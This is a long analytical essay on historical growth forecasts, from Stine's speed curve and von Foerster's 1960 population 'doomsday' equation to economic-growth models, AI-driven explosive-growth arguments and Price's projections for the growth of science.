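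Perhaps "near-infinite" meant only close to the speed of light. In *STINE*, a passage from his book *The Spike*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick (1997) considered how much energy that would take. At ordinary speeds, the energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, and near the speed of light it rises far more steeply. For a ship of 100 tons at 99.99% of the speed of light, Broderick gives more than 220 million megatons of TNT. The standard formula gives about 150 million, which is still about a thousand years of world energy use at the 2025 rate. Stine's energy curve would have covered this easily, since the sun produces that much in two thousandths of a second, but the extrapolation of speed would then depend on the extrapolation of energy, which also goes to infinity.

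Rockets have a further problem, because they must carry their own fuel. With the best chemical fuels, the exhaust leaves the engine at about 10,000 mph, and each additional 10,000 mph of speed multiplies the required launch mass by 2.7. A rocket ten times as fast as Apollo 10 would need tens of billions of tonnes of fuel for every tonne it delivered. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation behind these figures in 1903. Stine, a rocket engineer, must have used it, which is presumably why he put his hopes in some new drive or an anti-gravity machine.

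On Earth, people also have little use for such speeds. A craft in low orbit can reach the far side of the planet in 45 minutes, and anything faster tends to climb away from the surface. Even at much lower speeds, each doubling saves less time than the last. A 3,450-mile flight from New York to London takes six hours at 575 mph. Doubling the speed saves three hours, and doubling it again saves an hour and a half, while the kinetic energy quadruples each time.

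A careful reader in 1961 could have worked all of this out from published physics and some arithmetic. The fate of supersonic airliners was harder to foresee. In *thechnology*, a mailing-list debate from 1997, one participant argued that airliners would still be on their old curve without the fuel embargo and government bans on supersonic flight over land. Another replied that exponential growth often ends at barriers nobody expected, and that hardly anyone in 1970 would have named noise, pollution and oil politics as the barriers. This participant thought politics had instead pushed the curve beyond what was feasible and produced "the money-losing Concorde". The reply is more convincing, because the bans did not apply over the Atlantic, where Concorde had its best routes, and airlines still did not want more Concordes.

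### The envelope curve as a method

During the 1960s forecasters made the envelope curve a recognised technique. The OECD published a long survey of the field, Jantsch's *Technological forecasting in perspective*, in 1967, and Robert Ayres, a leading advocate of envelope curves, published his own book on forecasting in 1969. Ray Kurzweil later applied the same reasoning to successive computing technologies.

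Extrapolating an envelope curve corrects a real bias in engineers' forecasts, because it allows for inventions that specialists have not thought of. Clauser (1967), in *Conservatives*, observed that engineers' old forecasts invariably prove too cautious when compared with what followed. The problems in front of engineers look so formidable that they imagine a natural barrier ahead. An engineer who knew only propellers might have expected aircraft to stop getting faster in the 1940s.

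Extrapolating the curve assumes that a faster kind of vehicle will always succeed the current one. The curve doesn't show what that successor will be, so a forecaster has to look for one. In 1953 this was easy, because rockets already outran every aeroplane. In 1961 engineers had experimental nuclear rocket engines, which promised higher speeds than chemical ones, but still far below the speed of light. The same curve therefore gave a reasonable forecast for 1957 and an unreasonable one for 1982.

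The choice of points also matters, and some of Stine's are doubtful. No ship of 1800 sailed at anything like 40 mph, and the first flight at Mach 2 was in November 1953, not 1952. Old railway speed records are doubtful too. According to a University of Houston essay, onboard recorders clocked one American locomotive at 82 mph, but the 112 mph claimed by unofficial timers went into the record books.

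Small errors like these would not have changed the curve's general shape, but a different choice of what to count would have. The table shows speed doubling every 2.5 years between 1952 and 1961 because it switches from a crewed aeroplane to a crewed spacecraft. If it counted uncrewed rockets, the rise from the V-2 in 1944 to Sputnik in 1957 would give a doubling time of more than five years, and the steepest part of the curve would disappear. The reference point matters too, since everyone on Earth is already moving at about 67,000 mph relative to the sun, which is how engineers measure the Parker probe's speed.

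A curve of speed records also leaves out the speeds that changed most lives. Merril attributes to Davis the idea that a practical transport system must be "suitable for an aged grandmother visiting her grandchildren". Jet airliners meet that standard and have carried billions of people, but they never held the speed record. Fewer than a thousand people have been to orbit. So even while the trend continued, and space flight arrived roughly when Stine expected, the record speeds did little to change human life.

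Ayres later lost confidence in exponential growth. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) recalls that he had defended the envelope method by arguing that an economy has a lot of inertia, so past trends are more likely to continue than not. This is a fair argument for expecting next year's growth to resemble this year's, but it does not support a curve like Stine's, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. Ayres went through the causes of past growth, including trade, the division of labour and more efficient engines, and judged most of them close to exhaustion. He concluded that American growth was slowing and "could soon cease altogether". But growth continued, and the EIA's figures imply that the American economy was more than 40% larger in 2025 than in 2010. Examining causes is better than extending a line, but it does not guarantee a correct forecast.

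Broderick was harsher about Stine, calling the trend curves "totally bogus" because they joined four or five separate histories that had little to do with one another. Athletes keep breaking records too, he wrote, but no runner will ever cover a mile in a tenth of a second. But he himself expected a technological singularity around the middle of the twenty-first century. Broderick (1996), in *Re: PREDICTION*, suggested that a plausible future might resemble Stine's projections after another 50 or 100 years.

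Stine never formally withdrew the forecast. He published a sequel, Stine (1985), *State of the Art*, in the January 1985 issue of the magazine *Analog*, subtitled "Science Fiction is Still Too Conservative!" Broderick reports that Stine left out his most extreme trends in the sequel and predicted only that in a hundred years people everywhere would be numerous, rich and largely in control of nature. When Broderick asked him in the 1990s about the 1961 predictions, Stine repeated the sequel's title in reply.

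## Population and output: the equation that reached infinity in November 2026

Stine's expectation that the Earth would run out of room early in the twenty-first century had a precedent in *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which *Science* published in November 1960, a few months before his essay. *Doomsday* fitted a formula to two thousand years of population estimates and found that the number of people on Earth would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students at the University of Illinois.

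Critics could check the population curve properly because it had an equation and a margin of error, which the speed curve Stine described lacked, as well as a theory of why growth should accelerate.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his students thought people were different because they communicate. They argued that a population that can form coalitions eventually behaves like a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger coalition may play better. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) says the difference is that people, unlike bacteria, can think.

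The model follows from this idea in four steps:

1. Population N grows at a rate a per head, so dN/dt = aN.
2. Cooperation makes a rise with N. The authors assumed a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants to be estimated from the data.
3. Combining the two gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).
4. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant. At the date t₀ the denominator is zero and N is infinite.

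If k is exactly 1, this is the simplest hyperbolic equation. Growth per head at any date is k/(t₀ − t), so it depends only on the time left until t₀.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted the formula by least squares to 24 published estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The fit gave t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, with a typical deviation from the data of about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the formula is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until t₀. For 1960, with 67 years left, that gives 2.7 billion people, compared with an actual population of about 3 billion.

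Von Foerster and colleagues also estimated how accurately people in earlier periods could have predicted doomsday from the evidence of their own times. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Von Foerster's group put its own accuracy at about 10 years. The errors shrank mainly because the date was getting closer. As a share of the time left, the error was about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about 15% for Napoleon and for von Foerster's group.

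They also reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point, since 68 years is a small addition to nearly two thousand. But the extrapolation was enormous in terms of population growth. Under their formula, population rose 28-fold between the year 1 and 1958, which is fewer than five doublings, and would then double infinitely many times in the remaining 68 years.

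The formula also fits the distant past badly. It gives about 95 million people for the year 1, whereas most modern estimates lie between 170 and 300 million. Extended further back, it places the first human 200 billion years ago. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" notes that no astronomer had yet proposed a universe that old.

### A joke with a serious purpose

Von Foerster chose the exact day as a joke. A margin of 5.5 years covers spring 2021 to spring 2032. According to *Science*'s news story on the anniversary, excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), he looked near the middle of this range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday.

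Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population either. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported within weeks that he wanted an attention-getting way to show that accelerating growth leads to trouble. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, by the historian Alan MacEachern (2026), draws on von Foerster's papers to show that he and his co-authors first wrote that humanity would "choke" to death, then changed the line to say that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, kept such a straight face about the joke that he confused himself. When *Science* sent him a reader's letter about the paper, he wrote a withering rebuttal, then learned that the letter was also a joke and had to revise his reply in a hurry.

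The authors were serious about population control. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant as a thermostat holds a temperature. They thought the level mattered less than finding a way to maintain it. In 1960 this meant halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. They listed legislation and heavy taxes on larger families among the proposals others had made, and added that emigrants to space could unfortunately not receive a re-entry permit. MacEachern notes that the paper doesn't specify whether they meant voluntary birth control or coercion.

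Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, believes its larger point was that past data cannot predict a system able to regulate itself (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, 2026). That fits the ending, which urges people to take control, but it fits less well with another passage. There, von Foerster and his coauthors concluded "with considerable confidence" that because technology had fed humanity for a hundred generations, it would do so for at least three more. This was an ordinary extrapolation, which they evidently meant, and it has held up so far. Human ingenuity has kept the world mostly fed, as DeGeurin observes in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

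### Thirty years ahead of schedule

The table compares the formula with the UN's current estimates. The formula's values are for the start of each year and the UN's population figures are for the middle, which makes little difference before 2020.

| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | 2.1% |
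| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

For three decades the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science* from this period: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Both titles were reasonable descriptions of the total. Population fell below the prediction in about 1993, according to MacEachern's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). The formula gives 205 billion people at the start of 2026 and two trillion by mid-October, but the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

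The forecast's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate than in the total population. The rate peaked in the 1960s (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*), and after about 1975 it was below the formula's rate. The total stayed ahead of the formula for almost twenty more years only because the world had built up a 13% lead. In 1987 the forecast still looked good by total population, but growth was already about a quarter slower than the model required and was falling instead of rising.

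### The critics and the anniversary

Demographers disliked the paper from the start. In March 1961 *Science* printed letters from six critics and a reply from the three authors, indexed as Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), *Doomsday*. One objection was that a human population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, and it rules out an infinite population. But the formula's doubling time is about half the time remaining until November 2026, so it falls below nine months only in 2025, when the formula gives about 120 billion people.

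A more realistic limit on population growth would have applied earlier. The Hutterites, a North American religious community that rejected birth control and had access to modern medicine, grew by about 4% a year in the first half of the twentieth century, which is close to the fastest natural growth on record. The growth rate in the formula passes 4% in about 2002. Anyone could have worked out in 1960 that the formula had to fail early in the new century even if every family had as many children as the Hutterites.

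Harold Dorn, a public health expert, dismissed the paper in *Science* in 1962 as needing no extensive discussion. He predicted, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". Dorn was wrong about this, because the paper's forecast of world population stayed within about 13% of the actual figure for more than thirty years.

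The authors answered in April 1962 with a letter called "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for what follows from certain assumptions and "forecast" for a claim about what will happen. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is worded as a projection, in which population will approach infinity if it grows as it has in the past two millennia. But the authors also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which is worded as a forecast.

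Demographers had a better method. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was within roughly 2% of the actual population, while the doomsday formula was 12% too high. The formula used a single growth rate that could only rise. The UN's demographers projected births and deaths separately for each country, so they could let birth rates fall in some places while death rates fell in others.

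As the date approached, *Science* published a reassessment by Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He called the equation's failure a cautionary tale about "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances", as quoted by Slashdot. On the day itself, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reported a simpler explanation from Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, who said von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Cohen is right about the equation but a little unfair to von Foerster's paper, which ends by urging people to have fewer children.

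In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) repeated the fit with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. Hyperbolic growth with k = 1 is easy to recognise because a plot of 1/N falls in a straight line to zero. Yakovenko found such a line only between about 1700 and 2000, and it would reach zero in 2030 if extended. Growth had been exponential at first, doubling about every two thousand years, and had accelerated somewhat before 1700. In this century the line has bent away from zero, and his revised formula replaces the singularity with a population peak in 2030.

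The date of that peak is doubtful. Population is still growing by nearly 1% a year, and growth would have to stop within four years for that date to be right. The UN's demographers expect the peak in the 2080s, at a little over 10 billion. The finding about 1700 is more useful, because it suggests that the trend lasted three centuries rather than two thousand years.

### Why the feedback stopped

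For most of history, better technology led to more people. A new crop or a better plough produced more food, more children survived, and the larger population consumed most of the gain. Von Foerster's equation holds only if this continues and each improvement in living conditions raises the growth rate.

In the twentieth century the effect reversed. Medicine, sanitation and food supplies brought death rates down first, so world population ran ahead of the formula in the 1960s. Then parents had fewer children because they could expect them to survive. Fertility also fell because children cost more as they spent longer at school, and because more women had education and paid work. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have about 2.2 now. *Experts* (Nater, 2026), an article for an organisation that campaigns for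 smaller populations, reports that two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below 2.1, the level at which each generation replaces itself.

In November 1960 a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had just read about the paper in *Time*, anticipated this in a letter to von Foerster. She wrote that if women were allowed to have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon take care of itself. In the letter, which MacEachern found in the archive, she described a woman who had spent one pregnancy in a wheelchair, had begged for sterilisation, and was pregnant again. The letter writer was herself expecting an unplanned child in middle age. Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said.

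Her explanation was at least partly right. American regulators had approved the first contraceptive pill that May, while Canada did not legalise contraception until 1969. Governments also used force, in China's one-child policy and in India's sterilisation campaign of the 1970s. But birth rates fell in most countries without coercion or the heavy taxes on families that the paper mentioned.

The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the world has made the cut that the 1960 paper proposed. Population is still growing because death rates also fell, and because the large generations born before the decline have been having children. A reader in 1960 could not have known how far fertility would drop, but there was already evidence that it could. Birth rates had been falling in France since around 1800 and in most other industrial countries since the late nineteenth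 century. Families had become smaller in the richest countries, which were the obvious place to look for the effects of more wealth.

### From people to output

Economists later supplied the mechanism that the 1960 paper had only sketched. Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that one person's invention can benefit everyone. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions. His model has three parts:

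1. Output depends on technology A and on the number of people working a fixed amount of land, so each additional worker adds less than the one before.
2. Population adjusts until income per head is back at subsistence. Better technology therefore shows up as more people, not richer ones.
3. Technology grows at a rate proportional to population: (dA/dt)/A = gN, where g is a constant.

The second part implies that population's growth rate is proportional to technology's, and the third implies that technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Population's growth rate is therefore proportional to population itself, so dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant. This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1.

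Kremer found that population growth had risen roughly in line with population over most of history. He also tested, without fitting a curve, whether more people produce more ideas. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people do produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4, and Australia and Tasmania about 0.03. Their technologies ranked in much the same order, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

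The order is as Kremer predicted, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. For example, Eurasia had wheat, horses and cattle, while Australia had no comparable crops or animals to domesticate. The test supports the idea that larger populations helped growth, but it does not show that growth was proportional to population size.

Kremer knew that the second part of his model no longer held. Once technology improved faster than people could multiply, incomes rose above subsistence, and at high incomes families had fewer children. He added this effect to the model, so his theory explains both the acceleration and its end, and gives no reason to expect growth to continue to infinity.

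Robin Hanson, in "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), described the same history as a few periods of steady growth with abrupt changes between them. In his fit, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another speedup of that size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days.

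Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, and even that may be too strong. The prediction rests on only two transitions, and two ratios are not enough to establish a rule. The industrial figure, a doubling every 6.3 years or 11.6% a year, is also an estimate of where growth was heading rather than a rate the world had reached. China came close to that rate for three decades while catching up with richer countries, but the world has never sustained even half of it.

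David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, produced a more careful version in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019, and included random shocks to produce a range of possible futures. In the median case, output became infinite in 2047. Roodman did not believe this literally either. He took it as a sign that the forces behind past growth tend towards instability, and he noted that growth since about 1970 had been slower than the model implied.

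The random shocks improve on von Foerster's method because they show how much the date could vary if the model is correct. This range doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, which was the larger uncertainty in 1960, when the margin of 5.5 years also depended on the equation continuing to hold.

### Was there ever a single curve?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, questioned whether these curves describe anything real. He argued that the population and output figures for years before about 1500 are mostly guesses. Nobody counted the world's people in 5000 BC, so historians estimated their number from limited evidence and assumptions about how many people a given way of life could support. Economists often calculated ancient output by multiplying those population estimates by an assumed subsistence income.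 A smooth curve through such points may partly reflect the estimators' assumptions.

Estimates of world population in the year 1 range from 170 to 300 million. The doomsday formula missed all of them, yet it had fitted its 24 data points with a typical error of 7%. Von Foerster and his students had taken their figures from almanacs and encyclopedias as well as from demographers. They tried to leave out estimates that repeated one another, but removing repeats could not make the remaining estimates accurate.

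Garfinkel's other objection concerns the industrial revolution. If growth was very slow for thousands of years and then rose to a much higher level over two centuries, a hyperbola will fit the record fairly well, because it is also nearly flat for most of its length and steep at the end. But a one-time jump in growth would fit too, and it would give no reason to expect the continuing acceleration that a hyperbola implies.

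Yakovenko's result supports Garfinkel on this point, because it puts a change of regime at about 1700. The record since 1960 also supports him, because growth stopped accelerating, first in population and then in output. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973. The International Monetary Fund put growth in 2025 at a little over 3%, a rate that doubles output about every 22 years. A simple hyperbola that reached infinity in 2047 would require growth of about 5% in 2026, 10% in 2037 and 20% in 2042.

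Garfinkel's objections undermine using an ancient trend to predict a date, but they do not refute Kremer's theory of ideas. More inventors may well produce more inventions, and the acceleration may have ended because population stopped rising with output.

### The special century

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the great transformation of daily life in the United States had already happened, between 1870 and 1970. An American household in 1870 carried in its water and fuel, carried out its waste, and lit its rooms with candles or oil lamps. By 1970 almost every home had electricity, running water and an indoor toilet, and most had a telephone, a refrigerator and a car.

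Gordon pointed out that many of these changes can happen only once, such as replacing hauled buckets with running water or moving a country's population from farms to cities. Inventions since 1970 have mostly affected entertainment, communication and information, while kitchens, cars and aeroplanes have changed much less. An American from 1970 would need little help to live in a house of 2016, but someone from 1870 would have found a house of 1970 astonishing.

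His figures show a slowdown at the same time. Output per hour grew by 2.8% a year between 1920 and 1970, but by 1.6% between 1970 and 2014. Economists use the part of growth that more equipment and better education cannot explain as a rough measure of innovation. It fell from 1.9% a year to 0.6%, recovered for about a decade from 1994 as businesses adopted computers and the internet, and then slowed again.

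A common objection is that output statistics undercount recent progress, since a free map or a video call adds almost nothing to GDP. Gordon answered that the statistics left out even more in the special century, such as the full value of ending typhoid from dirty water. This is a good reply, because the digital economy would have to be undercounted by much more than earlier inventions were to remove a gap of over one percentage point a year.

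Gordon was less persuasive about the future. He projected that output per hour would grow by 1.2% a year between 2015 and 2040, partly because he foresaw no inventions that could match electricity or the car. This was also an extrapolation, from a decade of slow growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth in American businesses at about 2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The official measure leaves out government and farming, so it isn't exactly the one Gordon projected, but it has grown clearly faster than he expected.

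Gordon has a public bet with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expects AI to raise growth. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in American businesses averages more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. He is slightly ahead. Even if he wins, productivity growth of 2% a year would be a return to the long-run American average, not the start of an explosion.

Gordon's special century also fits poorly with the idea that transformation comes when world growth is fastest. World population and output grew fastest between about 1950 and 1973, when much of what he describes had already reached American cities. People's lives changed most when they first got clean water and electric light, whatever the growth rate was at the time. The change was large, but Americans in 1970 still had to work and still grew old.

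### Turning output into researchers

If falling birth rates broke the loop from output to people to ideas, computers that could do research might restore it. A richer society would buy more computers to do research, and their discoveries would make it richer still. Tom Davidson set out this argument at length in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy that defined explosive growth as at least 30% a year, enough to double output in less than three years.

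In Kremer's model, technology still grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, but that number now depends on output instead of births. If a fixed share of output is spent on AI systems that do research, and their price does not rise, then doubling output doubles their number. The growth rate is again proportional to the size of the economy, which gives the same hyperbolic equation. Factories can also build computers much faster than people can raise and educate children, so human reproduction no longer limits the number of researchers.

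Two conditions have to hold. The first is that ideas do not become harder to find too quickly, which is a concern because research has needed ever more people to sustain the same rate of progress. Suppose technology doubles, and the economy and the number of AI researchers double with it. If it now takes more than twice as many researchers to maintain the growth rate, growth slows. If it takes fewer than twice as many, growth accelerates.

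The other condition is that AI can do nearly all the work. If some essential tasks still need people, or depend on experiments that take a fixed time, those tasks will hold back the rest. A laboratory with a million AI researchers but only one machine for testing their ideas can progress only as fast as the machine can run the tests. AI already does a growing share of the research at the companies that develop it, but most of the economy is other work, such as building houses, caring for patients and moving goods.

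We can't check either condition by looking at early medieval population figures. Long-run growth curves offer some support for the theory that more researchers mean faster progress, and Kremer's comparison of islands offers a little more. But to find out whether machines can replace the researchers, we need evidence about machines.

Slower population growth has not obviously harmed output so far. Straus reports in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms* that a 2026 working paper by Acemoglu, Autor, Beirne and Scott found that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. Drawing on the paper, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative concludes from the past 70 years that the economic future depends on technology and policy as well as demography. Turner (2025) also argues in *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* that low fertility need not lead to stagnation.

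This is reassuring for any one country, but it is weak evidence against Kremer's theory. Ideas cross borders, so a country with few children can use inventions made elsewhere. The theory is about the number of potential inventors worldwide, which has kept growing since the demographic transition began, so there are no data yet on the effect of a worldwide decline.

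## Science: the forecasts that growth would level off

Derek de Solla Price, a British physicist who became a historian of science at Yale, plotted a curve as steep as those of Adams and Stine but concluded that growth would soon have to slow. According to *The father of scientometrics* (Marchant, 2010), he first noticed the curve in journal volumes stacked beside his bed, and went on to count papers. When his wife went into labour in 1950, he also plotted her contractions on graph paper to predict the time of birth, and became very angry when the prediction failed, according to the foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*.

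In the first edition of *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price reported that the number of scientific journals doubled every 10 to 15 years. According to Pendlebury in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Price called this a "fundamental law" and found that it had held since the early eighteenth century. The numbers of papers and scientists grew at similar rates.

The shorter doubling time, ten years, cannot apply to the whole period, because it would have multiplied science by a billion in three centuries. Price's book put the total growth over that time at five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, which implies a doubling about every 18 years. His conference paper *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (Price, 1965) raised the total to a little less than a million-fold, which implies a doubling about every 15 years.

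Price also proposed a mechanism. The average paper receives one citation a year, and each new paper cites about 12 old ones, so the literature grows by a twelfth, or about 8%, each year. This is closer to an accounting identity than to a cause. If the literature grows by 8% a year and each new paper cites 12 old ones, the old papers must receive about one citation each a year, whatever made the literature grow. The same arithmetic would hold if growth halved, with old papers receiving about half a citation each a year.

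### Most scientists who ever lived

Price's best-known statement is that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. It follows from the doubling time. Suppose people live for 45 years after becoming scientists, and the number of new scientists doubles every T years. The share of all scientists in history who are still alive is then

1 − 2^(−45/T)

With a doubling time of 15 years, 45 years is three doublings, so the share is 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%. With a doubling time of 10 years it is 96%, and with 20 years it is 79%.

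This formula does not include the date, so a scientist in 1800 could have said the same thing if growth had been equally fast until then. The figure therefore did not show that the 1960s were unusual. It would change only if growth changed. If the number of new scientists per year had stopped rising in 1963, the share of all scientists who were still alive would have fallen to about two-thirds by 2008.

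### A ceiling less than a century away

Price thought that science could not grow another hundredfold. If it did, he wrote, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population", and science would cost twice as much money as there was (quoted in Today in Science History's *Derek J. de Solla Price Quotes*). A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, which is 66 years at the fastest growth rate in his range and 100 at the slowest. He therefore put "scientific doomsday" less than a century away.

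According to the review in the New York Review of Books, scientific work already took up about 2% of the American labour force and 2% of national output, so a hundredfold increase would take 200% of each. The joke exaggerates slightly, because fewer than half of Americans were in the labour force, and the result would be closer to one scientist per person than two. But correcting this moves the date by only about one doubling time. There had to be some ceiling, and growth at the old rate would have reached it by about 2060.

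Growth would have to slow well before then, and Price believed that it already had. In his 1965 paper he wrote that the numbers of scientists and papers in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling further and further below the old trend since about 1950. He also wrote that the transition from free growth to saturation takes about three times the original doubling time, however high the ceiling is. By that rule, the "virtual breakdown" of growth in those countries would come 30 to 45 years after 1950, between 1980 and 1995.

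The rule is correct for a logistic curve if the transition runs from about 11% of the ceiling to the inflection point at 50%. It derives a date from an observed slowdown without estimating the ceiling, which makes it better than most forecasts of the period. But it depends on recognising when the slowdown starts. At 11% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 11%, from 8% a year to 7.1%. A war, a recession or a change in how librarians count journals could easily produce a drop of that size.

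Price expected developing countries to keep world science growing at its usual rate even as the leading countries slowed. He also thought no single country would again have a majority of the world's science.

### What happened to the growth of science

The scientific literature kept growing worldwide at close to Price's rate. The US National Science Foundation counted 3.3 million science and engineering papers in 2022, 59% more than ten years earlier. At that rate the number doubles every 15 years, which is at the slow end of Price's range. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, give a faster doubling time of 12 years and describe exponential growth as virtually uninterrupted. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) estimated 17 years for the whole period since the seventeenth century. Databases differ in which journals they include and add new ones over time, so nobody can measure the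 doubling time to within a year or two.

Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, conclude that this growth defied Price's prediction. They are right about the forecast in his 1963 book, but the one in his 1965 paper was more accurate. By 2022 China published 27% of the world's papers and the United States 14%, so newer scientific powers had sustained the growth and no country published a majority, as Price expected.

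Growth did slow in some of the places where he thought it would. Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* recounts that in 1994 the Caltech physicist David Goodstein argued that science had already reached "The Big Crunch". His main example was American physics, where the number of new PhDs had stopped growing exponentially around 1970. But he was describing one country, and largely one field, and the number of researchers elsewhere was still growing.

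The number of researchers is growing more slowly than the number of papers. UNESCO counted the equivalent of 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018, 13.7% more than in 2014, a rate that doubles the number every 22 years. If the whole world employed researchers at South Korea's rate of about 16 per thousand workers, there would be more than 50 million, or about two and a half more doublings. Price had proved that growth must slow at some point, but he assumed it would continue at the old rate right up to the ceiling. Slower growth can continue for much longer, so a forecast of levelling off needs evidence about timing as well as proof of a limit.

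AI has made it harder to interpret the number of papers. Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 that researchers who adopted language models then posted about a third to 60% more manuscripts, depending on the field. Their data ended in mid-2024, and models have improved greatly since. Some of the growth in papers in 2025 and 2026 may therefore reflect faster writing rather than more research. AI also weakens the half of Price's argument for a ceiling that assumed every scientist was a person. The half about money still holds, because research done by machines also costs money.

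Even before AI, knowledge did not grow in proportion to the number of papers. Price estimated that about half of all papers come from a group of authors whose size is the square root of the total, so that 1,000 of a country's million scientists would write half of its papers and an even larger share of the important ones. Doubling the number of scientists would then enlarge that group by only 41%. Later studies found that the square-root rule fits many fields badly, but his general point that output is unequal has held up. He also conjectured that the real extent of a field grows with the logarithm of the number of papers. If so, exponential growth in papers would bring only linear progress.

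### John Platt's single step

John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, extended Price's argument from science to most of modern life. In *The Step to Man*, Platt (1965) argued that humanity was in the middle of one steep climb between two plateaus, like a teenager growing into an adult, and he called his own generation "the hinge of history". He did not expect change to accelerate forever, and he thought countries like the United States might already be past the worst.

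This was also a forecast of an imminent transformation. Platt expected that in 30 or 40 years, if people avoided nuclear war, they would live in a rich, coordinated world society with abundant leisure and education for every child. Unlike Stine, he expected the transformation to finish. Daily life might then keep its new form for hundreds or thousands of years, as it had after people tamed horses.

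The table compares his main examples with what followed.

| Area | Growth Platt described | What he expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | From 60–70 mph to orbital speed in a century | No important increase | Correct so far |
| Bombs | A million-fold in about a decade | No need for larger ones | Correct: the largest test was in 1961 |
| Research spending | About 3% of the US economy | A plateau not far above 3% | About 3.5% in the early 2020s |
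| Population | Doubling every 30–40 years | Levelling off, by birth control or famine | Growth has slowed but not stopped |
| Accelerators | 100,000-fold in 35 years | Cost would slow growth | Partly correct |
| Communication | Sound and pictures around the world in two seconds | Little left but to extend the networks | Correct about delay, wrong about impact |
| Computers | About 100,000-fold in 20 years | A natural limit not far off | Wrong |

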